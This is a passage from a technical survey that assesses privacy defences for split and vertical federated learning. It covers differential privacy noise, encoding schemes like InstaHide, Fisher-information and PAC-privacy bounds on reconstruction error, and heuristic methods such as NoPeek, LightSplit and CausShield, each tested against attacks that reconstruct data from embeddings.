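The attack clearly failed on MNIST, but the noise may not be the only reason. The error barely changes while ε rises 80-fold. It is also worse than guessing mid-grey for every pixel, which would give an error of at most 1 if pixels range from −1 to 1. The attack seems to have broken down instead of extracting whatever information the noise had left. A server that knew about the defence could add the same kind of noise to its own embeddings and train its decoder on those, which might work considerably better. On MovieLens, the error falls steadily as the noise shrinks, and Mao and colleagues recommend an ε of around 1 for such data.

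The accuracy results need the same caution. On MovieLens with ε = 1, the correct film was among the model's top ten suggestions 50.6% of the time, compared with 56.6% without noise. But the published formula and settings imply Laplace noise with a scale of 2,560 on values of at most 10. The server also had columns of its own, so the model may have relied on those instead of the client's embeddings. A model trained on the server's columns alone would show how much the noisy embeddings contributed, but the published accuracy tables don't include one. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, accuracy fell from 76.2% without noise to 74.4% with ε = 4 and 65.3% with ε = 1. Mao and colleagues also count the random selection of batches as added privacy, although the server has to match the records in each batch with the client's.

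### Accuracy in other published systems

In an early study, *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested differential privacy on the heartbeat data that Khan and colleagues later used for encrypted training. With the strongest noise, accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 50%.

Mi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning with Adaptive Feature Embeddings*, tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by changing the embeddings before adding noise. They observed that real embeddings usually fill only part of the ball that clipping allows, so the client stretches them until the largest distance between them is about 2C. This is meant to make the same noise reduce accuracy less. The client also trains its encoder to move different classes further apart. It doesn't have the labels, so it guesses which records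 share a class by grouping the gradients that the server returns.

Two clients each held part of every record, and the label holder contributed no columns, so the model couldn't fall back on clean data. Plain noise lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the adjustments won back 2 to 7 of them:

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain noise | Accuracy, adjusted embeddings | Membership attack, no noise | Membership attack, adjusted embeddings |
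|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 77.2% | 79.3% | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| MNIST | 90.5% | 96.5% | 62.4% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 55.1% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| NUS-WIDE (photographs and tags) | 66.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 55.2% |

The Adult result is weaker than it looks because about 76% of the people in that dataset have the lower income, so a model that always predicted the lower income would score almost as well as the one with plain noise. Adding noise increased processing time by about 17%, and stretching the embeddings added another 80%. Neither step required extra messages.

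The formal guarantee is hard to assess. Mi and colleagues describe their values of ε only as "relatively generous", and their noise formula is proved only for ε below 1. They set δ to 0.01, which is far too large for a dataset of 48,000 people. Stretching embeddings after clipping them causes another problem. If typical embeddings lie within 0.5 of each other and C is 1, the client stretches everything fourfold, so an unusual patient's embedding could reach length 4, although the noise is set for a maximum of 1. The proof relies on an assumption about the replacement record that may not hold for unusual patients, who most need protection. Clipping again after stretching would fix the problem.

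*BVFLMSP* reports results for several values of ε. Its clients hold different kinds of data about the same cancer patients: clinical records, measurements of small RNA molecules and, in the three-client version, chemical marks on DNA. The paper measures accuracy by the C-index, which is roughly the probability that the model correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column of the table shows ε recalculated for privacy against the server. This recalculation leaves out any privacy gained from choosing batches at random and assumes that each batch held 1% of the patients.

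| Stated epsilon | C-index, two clients | C-index, three clients | Recalculated epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.732 | 0.715 | – |
| 10 | 0.712 | 0.662 | about 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.565 | 0.604 | about 80 |
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.537 | about 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.539 | about 18 |

Only the setting with ε = 10 kept most of the accuracy, and it guarantees practically no privacy against the server. The guarantee is this weak partly because the experiments used a constant of 1 in the noise formula instead of the 2 derived in the proof, which halved the noise. As evidence that ε = 10 still protects patients, *BVFLMSP* presents a plot where different patients' embeddings form separate clusters without noise and a single cloud with it. A plot can't establish differential privacy, and a trained decoder may find differences that aren't visible in it.

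However, the noise may not account for all of the loss at small ε. The same kind of model trained on one machine, also with noisy embeddings, reached 0.724 with two types of data at ε = 0.5. Splitting a network doesn't change the function it computes, so some other difference in training must explain why the split version did so much worse. For example, the two versions used different learning rates.

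*Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) adds noise to the raw images instead of the embeddings. Embeddings computed from the noisy images inherit their privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. The method then averages the embeddings of at least three clients before the training server sees them, which requires another party to do the averaging. (This report later covers protocols that add vectors without revealing the individual ones to anyone.) Final accuracy was within 2 to 2.5 percentage points of the unprotected system's.

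Zaland and colleagues report no ε, and a rough calculation suggests that the noise gives no useful privacy guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each lies between 0 and 1, the Euclidean distance between two images can be as large as 55, so noise with a variance of 0.1 gives an ε of about 16,000 for a single release. The evidence for protection therefore comes from tests. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the similarity (SSIM) between originals and reconstructions was 0.949 without protection, 0.922 with noise alone, 0.752 with averaging alone and 0.547 with both. Averaging alone lowered similarity much more than noise alone. They define the attacker's decoder as learning from embeddings of single images, so a decoder trained on averages might recover more. With a small convolutional network, the similarity was only 0.118 before any protection, which leaves little room to measure a defence's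 effect.

### Can an encoding hide records without so much noise?

InstaHide was a prominent attempt to avoid this loss of accuracy by transforming records to hide them while keeping what the model needs. It blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights, and then flips the sign of each pixel at random. The server trains on these encoded images. InstaHide won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, and its designers published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images.

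Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge in under an hour. They took absolute values, which removed the effect of the sign flips but left the original signs unknown. They then trained a network to recognise when two blends shared a private image, grouped the blends by shared image, and solved for that image. The recovered images were nearly identical to the originals. Blending in more images didn't help, and an attacker who had the public images could often recover a private image from a single blend.

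Carlini and colleagues also proved limits that apply to encodings in general, including noisy ones. The attacker in these theorems only has to identify which of two records with the same label produced a given encoding.

The theorem for encoders that serve many tasks has four premises:

1. The client encodes inputs separately from labels, and the same encoder serves every task.
2. The tasks are varied. There is a list of yes-or-no questions about the records such that, whatever list of answers someone writes down, a random record's true answers differ from it on at least a share γ of the questions, with a probability of 99%. For many independent, evenly balanced questions, γ is close to one half.
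3. Models trained on the encodings are useful. Given an encoded record, they answer these questions with an average error rate of e.
4. The attacker can run the encoder and the training algorithm, and can draw typical records.

The attacker trains one model per question, applies all the models to the encoding, and compares their answers with the true answers for one of the two candidates. If that candidate is the right one, the answers differ on a share e of the questions on average, so they differ on a share γ or more at most e/γ of the time. If it is the wrong one, they almost always differ on at least a share γ of them. The attack's true-positive rate therefore exceeds its false-positive rate by at least 0.99 − e/γ, which is 77 percentage points when e = 0.1 and γ = 0.45.

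A frozen public encoder such as CLIP comes close to meeting these premises, because it is valued for being useful across many tasks. An encoder that the hospital and the server train together for one task doesn't meet the first premise, because it could in principle discard all information irrelevant to the prediction.

Another theorem allows the encoder to depend on a single task. It assumes that each label applies to half of the records and that the model's error rate on encoded records is e for both labels. Then, for any τ between 0 and 1, either an efficient attack picks the right record with a probability at least 1/2 − e − τ above guessing, or the parties can efficiently learn the task with an accuracy of at least 1 − τ, or both. The theorem includes the second possibility because an encoder could send only the correct label, which would hide everything else about the record and still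 allow perfect predictions.

Few medical or financial predictions can be perfect, which often rules out the second possibility. Suppose nobody can predict debt from hospital records with more than 80% accuracy, and a model trained on the hospital's embeddings reaches 70%. Then for any small τ, some attack must succeed almost 20 percentage points more often than guessing.

The theorem applies only partly to a jointly trained encoder. It requires an attacker who can run the encoder, which a split learning server usually can't do, although it may be able to build a good substitute. It also requires the accuracy to come from the encoded record itself. In the running example, the bank's columns could make the joint prediction accurate while the hospital's embedding revealed almost nothing. On the other hand, the theorem considers one encoding by a fixed encoder, whereas joint training gives the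 server more information by also sending embeddings from the early epochs, before the encoder has learned what to discard.

Carlini and colleagues prove another theorem about encodings of whole datasets, but for a dataset of n records it guarantees an advantage of only about 1/(3n), which even strong differential privacy permits. They also point out that a server with encoded records can combine them with its own data to train models the client never agreed to.

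These theorems do not prove that an attacker can reconstruct a record. Telling two patients' embeddings apart is much easier than recovering either patient's test results, and Carlini and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a useful encoding can prevent recovery. A client willing to give up indistinguishability might therefore need much less noise, if it can prove a minimum error for any reconstruction.

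## Provable limits on reconstruction error

A minimum reconstruction error is a weaker goal than the indistinguishability that Carlini and colleagues studied. It is a guarantee that, whatever method the attacker uses, the average error of the reconstructions stays above a stated number B:

E‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ B.

Here x is a record with d values, x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction, and E is the average over records and noise. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* that guarantees about membership are of little use when membership isn't secret. In the hospital's case, membership isn't secret once the parties have matched their records.

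### Fisher information and prior knowledge

Fisher information measures how sharply a noisy embedding responds to small changes in the input. Suppose the hospital sends a test result x as 2x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Fisher information is (2/0.5)² = 16. An attacker who halves the message gets x plus an error with a variance of 1/16, the reciprocal of the Fisher information. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased guess (one whose errors average to zero for every value of x) can have a lower variance.

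For a record with many values, the Fisher information is a matrix:

I(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x)/σ².

The Jacobian J(x) contains the derivative of every number in the embedding with respect to every input value, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each eigenvalue of I(x) gives the information along one direction, which is a combination of input values. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues.

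Real attackers aren't unbiased. If they know the average test result, they can guess it every time, and their mean squared error will equal the variance of the results however noisy the embedding is. The bound must therefore account for what the attacker already knows. This prior information, S, measures how sharply the probability of a record changes as its values change. For a single normally distributed value with variance τ², S is 1/τ². The van Trees inequality adds S to the information from the embedding, I, so the mean squared error for a single value is at least 1/(I + S).

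### The inverse of a trace and the trace of an inverse

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, used this inequality to derive a bound that holds for any attacker, even one who knows the encoder and the distribution of the data:

E‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ d / (Tr E[I(x)] + Tr S).

Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, replaced it with a tighter one:

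E‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ (1/d) · Tr((E[I(x)] + S)⁻¹).

The older bound adds up the information in all directions and then inverts the total. The newer bound inverts the information matrix first, so a direction with little information still contributes a large error.

Suppose a record has two independent test results, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The encoder multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The embedding provides Fisher information of 100 about the first result and 0.01 about the second, and the prior provides 1 about each.

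| Calculation | Average error |
|---|---|
| Older bound: 2 / (100 + 0.01 + 1 + 1) | 0.02 |
| Newer bound: ½ (1/101 + 1/1.01) | 0.50 |
| Guessing without the embedding | 1.00 |

In this example, the best possible attack has an error of exactly 0.50. The older bound is valid but far too low, because the large amount of information about the first result dominates the calculation. The two bounds agree when the information is the same in every direction, and otherwise the newer one is higher.

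An average of 0.50 doesn't protect both results, though. The attacker learns the first to within about 0.1 and almost nothing about the second.

Both formulas apply to a single embedding, but in joint training the information from each epoch's noisy embedding adds up. If the encoder stayed the same for 100 epochs, the two information values would rise to 10,000 and 1, and the newer bound would fall to 0.25.

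### Hiding directions without noise

Both of these bounds fall to zero for an encoder without noise if it responds at least slightly to every direction in the input. But an encoder can also discard some directions completely. Hwang and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything the encoder discards. Then

E‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ (1/d) · Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹).

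The proof starts from the fact that moving a record along a discarded direction doesn't change its embedding. The attacker's reconstruction depends only on the embedding, so it doesn't change either. The attacker can therefore estimate the record's position along that direction only from the prior and what the embedding reveals about the rest of the record.

Suppose the hospital has 20 independent columns, each with a variance of 1, and a linear encoder that turns them into five numbers. The encoder discards 15 directions, so the average error is at least 15/20, or 0.75. An encoder that turned the 20 columns into 64 numbers would normally discard nothing, so the bound would be zero.

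Discarding a direction gives little protection if the attacker can guess it from the rest of the record. Suppose an encoder sends one of two test results and drops the other. The bound is 0.5 if the results are independent, but only 0.01 if their correlation is 0.99, because the first result then nearly determines the second. If the bank's columns also help to predict a patient's test results, S has to include that knowledge, or the calculated bound will be too high.

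The bound counts only directions that the encoder discards for every record. With joint training, the encoder may also discard different directions in different epochs, and the embeddings from those epochs may together reveal all of them. Freezing the encoder avoids this.

### How close attacks come to the bounds

Hwang and colleagues tested their bounds on random Gaussian data, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They used two attacks on the images. One searched for an input that matched the embedding, using a diffusion model (an image generator) to favour plausible pictures, and the other used a trained decoder. For Gaussian data and linear encoders, they could also calculate the best possible attack.

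With linear encoders, the error of that best attack exactly equaled the newer bound. The error of the attacks on images never fell below the bound and was reasonably close to it in most cases. The 2023 bound was tight only when the encoder added noise and its output was much larger than its input. When Hwang and colleagues made the encoder respond much more strongly to some directions than to others, the attacks became less accurate and the newer bound rose, but the 2023 bound stayed the same.

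The bounds also held for deep encoders, which were the first layers of a small network for MNIST and of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They were looser when the network was split in the middle or late, especially after training. Hwang and colleagues can't tell whether their bound understates the protection or their attack was too weak. A weak attack is plausible, because they attacked deep encoders only with the search, and on linear encoders the decoder had done better than the search whenever the embedding was smaller than the input. Each image result is also an average over only 16 pictures.

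### What the protection costs in accuracy

Maeng and colleagues choose how much noise to add using dFIL, the trace of the Fisher information matrix divided by the number of input values, d. An unbiased attacker's error can't be lower than 1/dFIL, which they set to 10 and 100 in their split inference tests. An attacker who ignored the embedding and guessed the average picture would have an error much smaller than 10, so at these settings access to the embedding lowers the guaranteed minimum average error very little.

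Besides adding noise, the method trains the network with similar noise, narrows the embedding with an extra layer, and uses a training objective that favors a strong signal relative to the noise the encoder would need. The table shows accuracy with ResNet-18.

| Dataset and split | No protection | 1/dFIL = 10, noise only | 1/dFIL = 10, all measures | 1/dFIL = 100, all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
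| CIFAR-10, early | 92.7% | 10.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, middle | 92.7% | 22.1% | 91.4% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10, late | 92.7% | 78.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100, early | 72.1% | 1.0% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100, middle | 72.1% | 2.0% | 59.5% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-100, late | 72.1% | 8.6% | 65.8% | 39.2% |

Noise alone often reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The other measures recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10 if the client held enough layers, but accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 task still fell by at least six points.

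Training on protected embeddings cost more. Maeng and colleagues froze an encoder, sent noisy embeddings of the CIFAR-10 training set, and trained the remaining layers on them. Accuracy depended on the data used to train the encoder:

| Data used to train the encoder | 1/dFIL = 10 | 1/dFIL = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 75.5% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2% | 70.3% |
| A separate fifth of CIFAR-10 | 82.0% | 78.7% |

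The noise may not explain the whole gap from 92.7%, since a frozen encoder can also reduce accuracy. These experiments set the noise using the trace. The newer bound might justify less noise for the same guaranteed error, but Hwang and colleagues measured reconstruction, not accuracy.

Maeng and colleagues also compared their method with differential privacy, setting both to guarantee the same minimum error against an unbiased attacker. At a guaranteed minimum error of 0.01, accuracy was 87.5% with their method and 33% with differential privacy. But SDAR's recognisable reconstructions, described earlier, had an error of 0.0212 on the same scale, with pixels ranging from 0 to 1. The comparison therefore covers only guarantees too weak to rule out recognisable pictures. Differential privacy also protects against attacks that a limit on reconstruction error doesn't address.

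### When the calculated bound can be wrong

The theorems require records with a smooth probability distribution, which photographs don't have. Both papers therefore add Gaussian noise to each picture and treat the noisy picture as the record. Hwang and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so an attacker who recovered the clean picture perfectly would have an error of 0.01 when measured against the noisy one. With the 0.25 used in most of the 2023 image tests, the error would be 0.0625. A bound below these values doesn't rule out perfect recovery of the original. When Maeng and colleagues reduced the added noise to 0.01, an attack had an error below the calculated bound. Diagnosis codes and yes-or-no answers in hospital tables don't have smooth distributions either.

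Maeng and colleagues suspect that the bound failed because they estimated the prior information, S, badly. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so S must be estimated with a trained model. If the estimate is too small, the bound is too high. Hwang and colleagues got better estimates from public diffusion models, but even these estimates sometimes failed a basic consistency check.

The noise-free bound is also no longer a proof if directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues are counted as discarded. Hwang and colleagues count a direction as discarded if its eigenvalue is less than 0.0001 times the largest. Suppose an encoder sends one test result unchanged and the other multiplied by 0.005, without noise. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.000025, so the second result counts as hidden and the bound is 0.5. But the attacker can divide by 0.005 and recover the second result exactly.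 In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, attacks had lower error than the bound when the threshold was 0.01 but not when it was 0.0001, which supports the smaller threshold but doesn't prove that the bound holds.

Counting only eigenvalues of exactly zero would fix this problem, but the eigenvalues come from a sample of 256 pictures. The encoder might respond to some directions only for pictures outside the sample, and the calculation would wrongly count those directions as discarded. A client can avoid identifying discarded directions by adding a little noise and using the bound for noisy encoders. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.019.

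### What a high average error doesn't prevent

The guarantee applies only to the average error over the population, not to the error for each patient. An attacker could recover one record in 100 exactly and still have an average error of 0.50 if the error on the others was 0.505. No bound of this kind can cover each record separately, because an attacker who always guessed Anna's record would be exactly right about Anna. Maeng and colleagues suggest calculating dFIL for each record so that the client can detect unusually exposed ones and handle them differently.

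A high pixel error also doesn't guarantee that a picture is unrecognisable. Hwang and colleagues extend their bounds to the feature-based measure LPIPS. These bounds held in their tests but were looser, and they barely changed with embedding size once the embedding was smaller than the input.

As a practical measure, they propose the ratio-to-ceiling, or RTC:

RTC = ln(ceiling / bound).

The ceiling is the value the error bound would have if the embedding revealed nothing. In the example with two test results, RTC is ln(1.00/0.50), or 0.69. An RTC of 0.01 means the embedding lowers the bound by about 1%. Reconstructions with an RTC below 0.01 generally showed little meaningful content, but some MNIST digits were still recognisable at 0.005.

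Hwang and colleagues explain the MNIST result by averaging all the training images of each digit. The average image of a 7 looks much like any single 7, so an attacker who learns only the label can produce a good likeness. A useful embedding has to reveal the label, so it can't prevent this. Images of cats, by contrast, differ too much for their average to resemble any one of them.

Safe values of RTC therefore depend on the data, and thresholds derived from image data may not suit tabular data. If a hospital's embedding revealed one of 20 independent columns exactly and nothing else, RTC would be only 0.05, even though every patient's value in that column would be exposed.

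The guarantee doesn't cover attributes, because dFIL is an average over input dimensions. With 3,072 pixel values and a dFIL of 0.1, the total information is about 307. If it all lay in one direction, the attacker could measure that direction accurately, and it might correspond to a diagnosis. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't prevent such inference. The bound also doesn't protect membership, since a server can match embeddings to records it already has without reconstructing anything.

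### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) introduced a more general framework that can cover inference of attributes and membership as well as reconstruction. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The client chooses what counts as a successful attack, such as estimating a blood pressure to within five points or naming the right diagnosis. The guarantee limits any attacker's probability of success, even if the attacker knows the encoder and the data distribution.

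Let p be the attacker's best chance of success before seeing the embedding, and q the chance afterwards. Then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ MI,

where MI is the mutual information between the record and the embedding, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. For the example with two test results, MI is about 2.3. If the attacker had to say which of 100 equally likely ranges the first result falls in, the chance of success would be 1% without the embedding and at most 64% with it. The best attack would actually succeed about 20% of the time. Xiao and Devadas (2025), in *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization*, acknowledge that existing bounds are still conservative for many complicated attacks.

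To choose the noise, the client runs the encoder on many sample records and measures how much the embeddings vary in each direction. It then adds more noise where they vary more. This avoids the worst-case calculation that differential privacy requires, but the guarantee depends on the samples representing the real data.

Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024), in *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, applied the PAC privacy framework to encoded training data. They combined noise with methods such as mixing and shuffling and proved limits on reconstruction and membership inference. They also proved that no encoding of this kind that supports effective learning can offer cryptographic secrecy in the worst case. Hwang and colleagues object that nobody has tested PAC privacy's bounds for encodings against realistic attacks.

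Repeated messages about the same record are also a problem here. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the total leakage in the PAC calculation can grow with the square of the number of releases, so the calculated leakage over 100 epochs could be 10,000 times that of one epoch. The alternative is to set the noise for the worst case, which requires roughly as much noise as differential privacy.

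These limits on what an embedding reveals do not cover the finished model. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) derives a separate bound for models trained with differentially private gradients. It limits how accurately anyone who sees the model's weights throughout training can reconstruct a training record, even if they know all the other records.

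## Transformations tested only against known attacks

A client can also alter its embeddings so that known attacks fail, without proof that the change stops other attacks. It may train the encoder differently, multiply each embedding by a fixed matrix or delete part of the embedding. These methods usually lower accuracy by only a few points and need little computation, so researchers keep proposing new ones. InstaHide was one of these methods, and its public challenge was broken within an hour.

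### Penalising dependence on the input

NoPeek, which Vepakomma and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises the encoder when its embeddings depend strongly on the inputs. The penalty uses distance correlation. For a batch of records, the client computes the distance a_ij between inputs i and j, and the distance b_ij between their embeddings. From each a_ij it subtracts the averages of row i and column j and adds the overall average, which gives A_ij. It turns b_ij into B_ij in the same way. Then

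dCor² = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² · Σ B_ij²).

Distance correlation (dCor) is high when patients with similar records also have similar embeddings. Training minimises L + α · dCor, where L is the ordinary loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty needs no labels, so the hospital could use it.

An attacker can still recover the input when the distance correlation is low. Suppose an encoder replaced each test result between 1 and 1,000 with its position in a fixed random shuffle of those numbers. Similar results would get unrelated codes, so the distance correlation would be close to zero, but anyone with the shuffled list could recover every result exactly.

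The penalty can also be slow to compute, because a batch of 64 records has 2,016 pairs. Wang, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models* that NoPeek hardly affected the accuracy of a ResNet-18 but made training much slower. With an image transformer, training took about 16 times as long. *CausShield* points out that a protection the encoder learns during joint training isn't yet in place in the first epochs. A server could keep the early embeddings and attack those.

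### Training against a simulated attacker

The client can instead attack itself during training, alternating between two steps:

1. A decoder D learns to reconstruct the inputs from the current embeddings.
2. The encoder f changes so that the model still predicts well but the decoder does badly.

In symbols, the encoder minimises

L − δ · min_D ‖D(f(x)) − x‖²,

where a larger δ gives more weight to privacy.

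An encoder can make the decoder it was trained against fail without removing any information from the embedding. If it flipped the sign of every number, a decoder trained on the old signs would fail, but a new decoder would do as well as the old one did before the flip. A fair test therefore requires freezing the finished encoder and training a new decoder from scratch.

ResSFL (2022) trains a resistant encoder in advance and gives it to the clients as a starting point, which helps protect the early epochs. According to *CausShield*, ResSFL needs labels, which the hospital doesn't have. DISCO (2021) learns a filter that removes the image-embedding channels that carry the most sensitive information.

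### Deleting part of the embedding

Quantisation rounds each number in the embedding to one of a few levels. Hashing can reduce the embedding to a string of bits by keeping only the sign of each number. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it must give similar records similar codes so that the server can learn from them. A projection keeps a small number of weighted sums of the coordinates. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero, while pruning removes values according to a rule. Soteria, for example, removes the values that would help an attacker most.

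*CausShield* credits a hashing method called HashVFL with making embeddings irreversible. Counting bits supports this for photographs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, so a 64-bit code can't specify it exactly. But 20 yes-or-no diagnoses take only 20 bits, so a 64-bit code can hold them all. If the encoder keeps changing, the codes from 100 epochs can also reveal up to 6,400 bits about the same record.

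Some systems save traffic by sending only the largest values in each embedding, along with their positions. Cihangiroglu and colleagues point out that the server can tell from the positions which features each record activated most strongly.

### Adding learned noise

Shredder (2020) looks for noise that a trained network can tolerate. It freezes the network's weights, adds random noise to the embeddings, and adjusts the noise by gradient descent so that the predictions become accurate again while the noise stays large. Repeating this many times produces a collection of noise patterns, and the client draws from it when making a prediction.

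The trained noise doesn't provide differential privacy, because training moves it into directions that matter little for the prediction and nothing limits how far apart two records' embeddings can be. An attacker who obtained the noise patterns and could run the encoder could produce any number of noisy embeddings and train a decoder on them.

### What a fair test requires

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. Most of the methods here have no key, so a fair test has to give the attacker the whole method. Three questions help to judge a published result:

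- **Did the attacker know the defence?** This includes any fixed matrix, filter or noise distribution, since the server often has to know these to train its own layers.
- **Did the attacker retrain on protected embeddings?** A decoder trained on ordinary embeddings may fail merely because the protected ones look unfamiliar.
- **Did the attacker have realistic auxiliary data?** A company that processes brain scans can probably find other brain scans.

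Zhang (2021), in *Computational Privacy with Split Learning*, built a similar benchmark. It varied how many pairs of inputs and embeddings the attacker had, and whether the attacker knew the model's parameters and the general distribution of the data. It also measured how well the attacker could predict sensitive attributes, since a reconstruction may reveal these even if it looks poor.

The attack also has to work when the defence is switched off. Accuracy and leakage should be measured on the same trained model, because a network that has learned nothing may not leak anything.

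Several older methods did badly once attackers adapted, as token shuffling did in Leggio and colleagues' tests. Cihangiroglu and colleagues report that adaptive attackers can defeat NoPeek, Shredder, DISCO and patch shuffling by learning from the protected embeddings. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* tests an attacker who has the client's weights and an image generator. DISCO also gave little protection against this attack, and NoPeek did somewhat better.

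### LightSplit

LightSplit (May 2026) combines a random projection with a training penalty. Cihangiroglu and colleagues reduce each embedding z from 4,096 numbers to 512, 256 or 128 by computing Rᵀz. R has random, mutually perpendicular columns of length 1. The server generates R once and sends it to every client, so it isn't secret. The server then expands the reduced embedding back to 4,096 numbers, either by multiplying by R or by using a small network it trains for this purpose.

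By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection roughly preserves the distances between points, so classes that were far apart stay apart. But it also preserves differences between individual records, so the client adds a compaction penalty equal to λ times the squared distance of each projected embedding from its class average. Computing the penalty requires labels, which the hospital does not have, so it could use only the projection.

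The main attack was SDAR, which trains a substitute for the client's encoder. The attacker knew the projection R and included it in the substitute, so the attack adapted to that part of the defence. But this was the only change to SDAR's published code, so the substitute apparently trained without the compaction penalty. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with U-shaped split learning. The trained compressor is an ordinary method for reducing traffic.

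| Protection | Error, level 4 | SSIM, level 4 | Error, level 7 | SSIM, level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0076 | 0.83 | 0.0232 | 0.57 |
| Trained compressor, 8 times smaller | 0.0185 | 0.68 | 0.0489 | 0.27 |
| Projection, 8 times smaller | 0.0163 | 0.52 | 0.0303 | 0.36 |
| The same, with λ = 0.1 | 0.0191 | 0.53 | 0.1100 | 0.09 |
| Projection, 32 times smaller | 0.0243 | 0.35 | 0.0998 | 0.08 |
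| The same, with λ = 0.1 | 0.1486 | −0.04 | 0.0735 | 0.12 |

At level 4, the eightfold projection isn't enough by itself. Its error is below the 0.0212 at which SDAR's pictures were recognisable in the original tests, and Cihangiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that object shapes survive. At level 7, it did slightly worse than the trained compressor, which wasn't designed for privacy. The errors above 0.067 are higher than those of the useless pictures described earlier, so the attack itself seems to have failed in those cases, and a better one might recover more from the same embeddings.

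The UnSplit results are even less informative, because the attack returned black images at every setting, including for networks that had failed to learn and were only 10% to 11% accurate.

A third test gives better evidence for LightSplit. Cihangiroglu and colleagues trained a decoder on the client's own inputs and protected embeddings, which a real server wouldn't normally have. Its reconstructions were up to 7.2 times further from the originals than those made without protection, as measured by LPIPS, which compares image features. But the researchers caution that images close to what an image generator can produce can be recovered from far fewer measurements than they have pixels.

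The accuracy tests used a different network, ResNet-18, with a shared encoder and no compaction penalty. Depending on the projection size and the server's method, accuracy fell from 87.2% to between 82.0% and 84.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 59.5% to between 51.3% and 56.5% on CIFAR-100. According to the abstract, the method keeps more than 95% of the original accuracy at a 32-fold reduction, but these networks kept 94% to 95% on CIFAR-10 and 86% to 88% on CIFAR-100.

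Compaction reduced accuracy much more when each client had its own encoder. With λ = 0.01, accuracy in the deeper split dropped by a third in one version and by 70% in the other. Sharing an encoder avoids most of this loss, but then any dishonest client can pass the encoder's weights to the server.

### CausShield

*CausShield* (June 2026) is designed to let parties without labels, like the hospital, send only the "causal" part of a picture, meaning the part that determines its class. Before training, the client makes a copy of each picture with the same shapes but different colours. In each round, it trains its encoder for 20 to 30 extra steps on pairs of originals and copies before sending anything.

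The extra training uses a matrix C. Entry C_jk is the correlation, across a batch, between number j in the embeddings of the originals and number k in the embeddings of the recoloured copies. The client minimises

½ ‖C − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. This pushes the diagonal entries towards 1, so that changing the colours doesn't change the embedding, and the other entries towards 0, so that no two numbers repeat the same information. A second network scores how useful each number is, and the encoder learns to put more information into the weak ones.

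So "causal" here means "unaffected by recolouring". Shape counts as causal, yet shape identifies a face or reveals a tumour. A hospital's table also has no obvious equivalent of colour. The objective gives little reason to expect individual detail to disappear, since Barlow Twins, a 2021 method for learning image features without labels, uses nearly the same objective to make features more informative.

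The paper includes a theorem that sending only causal components raises the attacker's minimum error, but it assumes that the causal and non-causal parts separate cleanly and that the causal part hardly varies within a class. The second assumption already implies that an attacker can't tell apart two patients with the same label, because their embeddings are nearly the same. The theorem doesn't establish that the trained encoder produces such similar embeddings, so that remains an open question.

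Against URVFL, the hijacking attack that uses labels to avoid detection, CausShield raised the reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 from about 0.017 to 0.069. The SSIM was still 0.415, which would fit images with the wrong colours but partly correct shapes. Another defence, which adds directed noise, reached a lower SSIM of 0.304, but its accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 69.2% for CausShield and 71.8% without protection. CausShield also lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 56.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 63.3% to 58.5% on ImageNet.

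The other attack was UnSplit, which is a poor test on CIFAR-10. In the examples shown, its errors were between 0.048 and 0.082 even without any defence, about as high as those of useless pictures.

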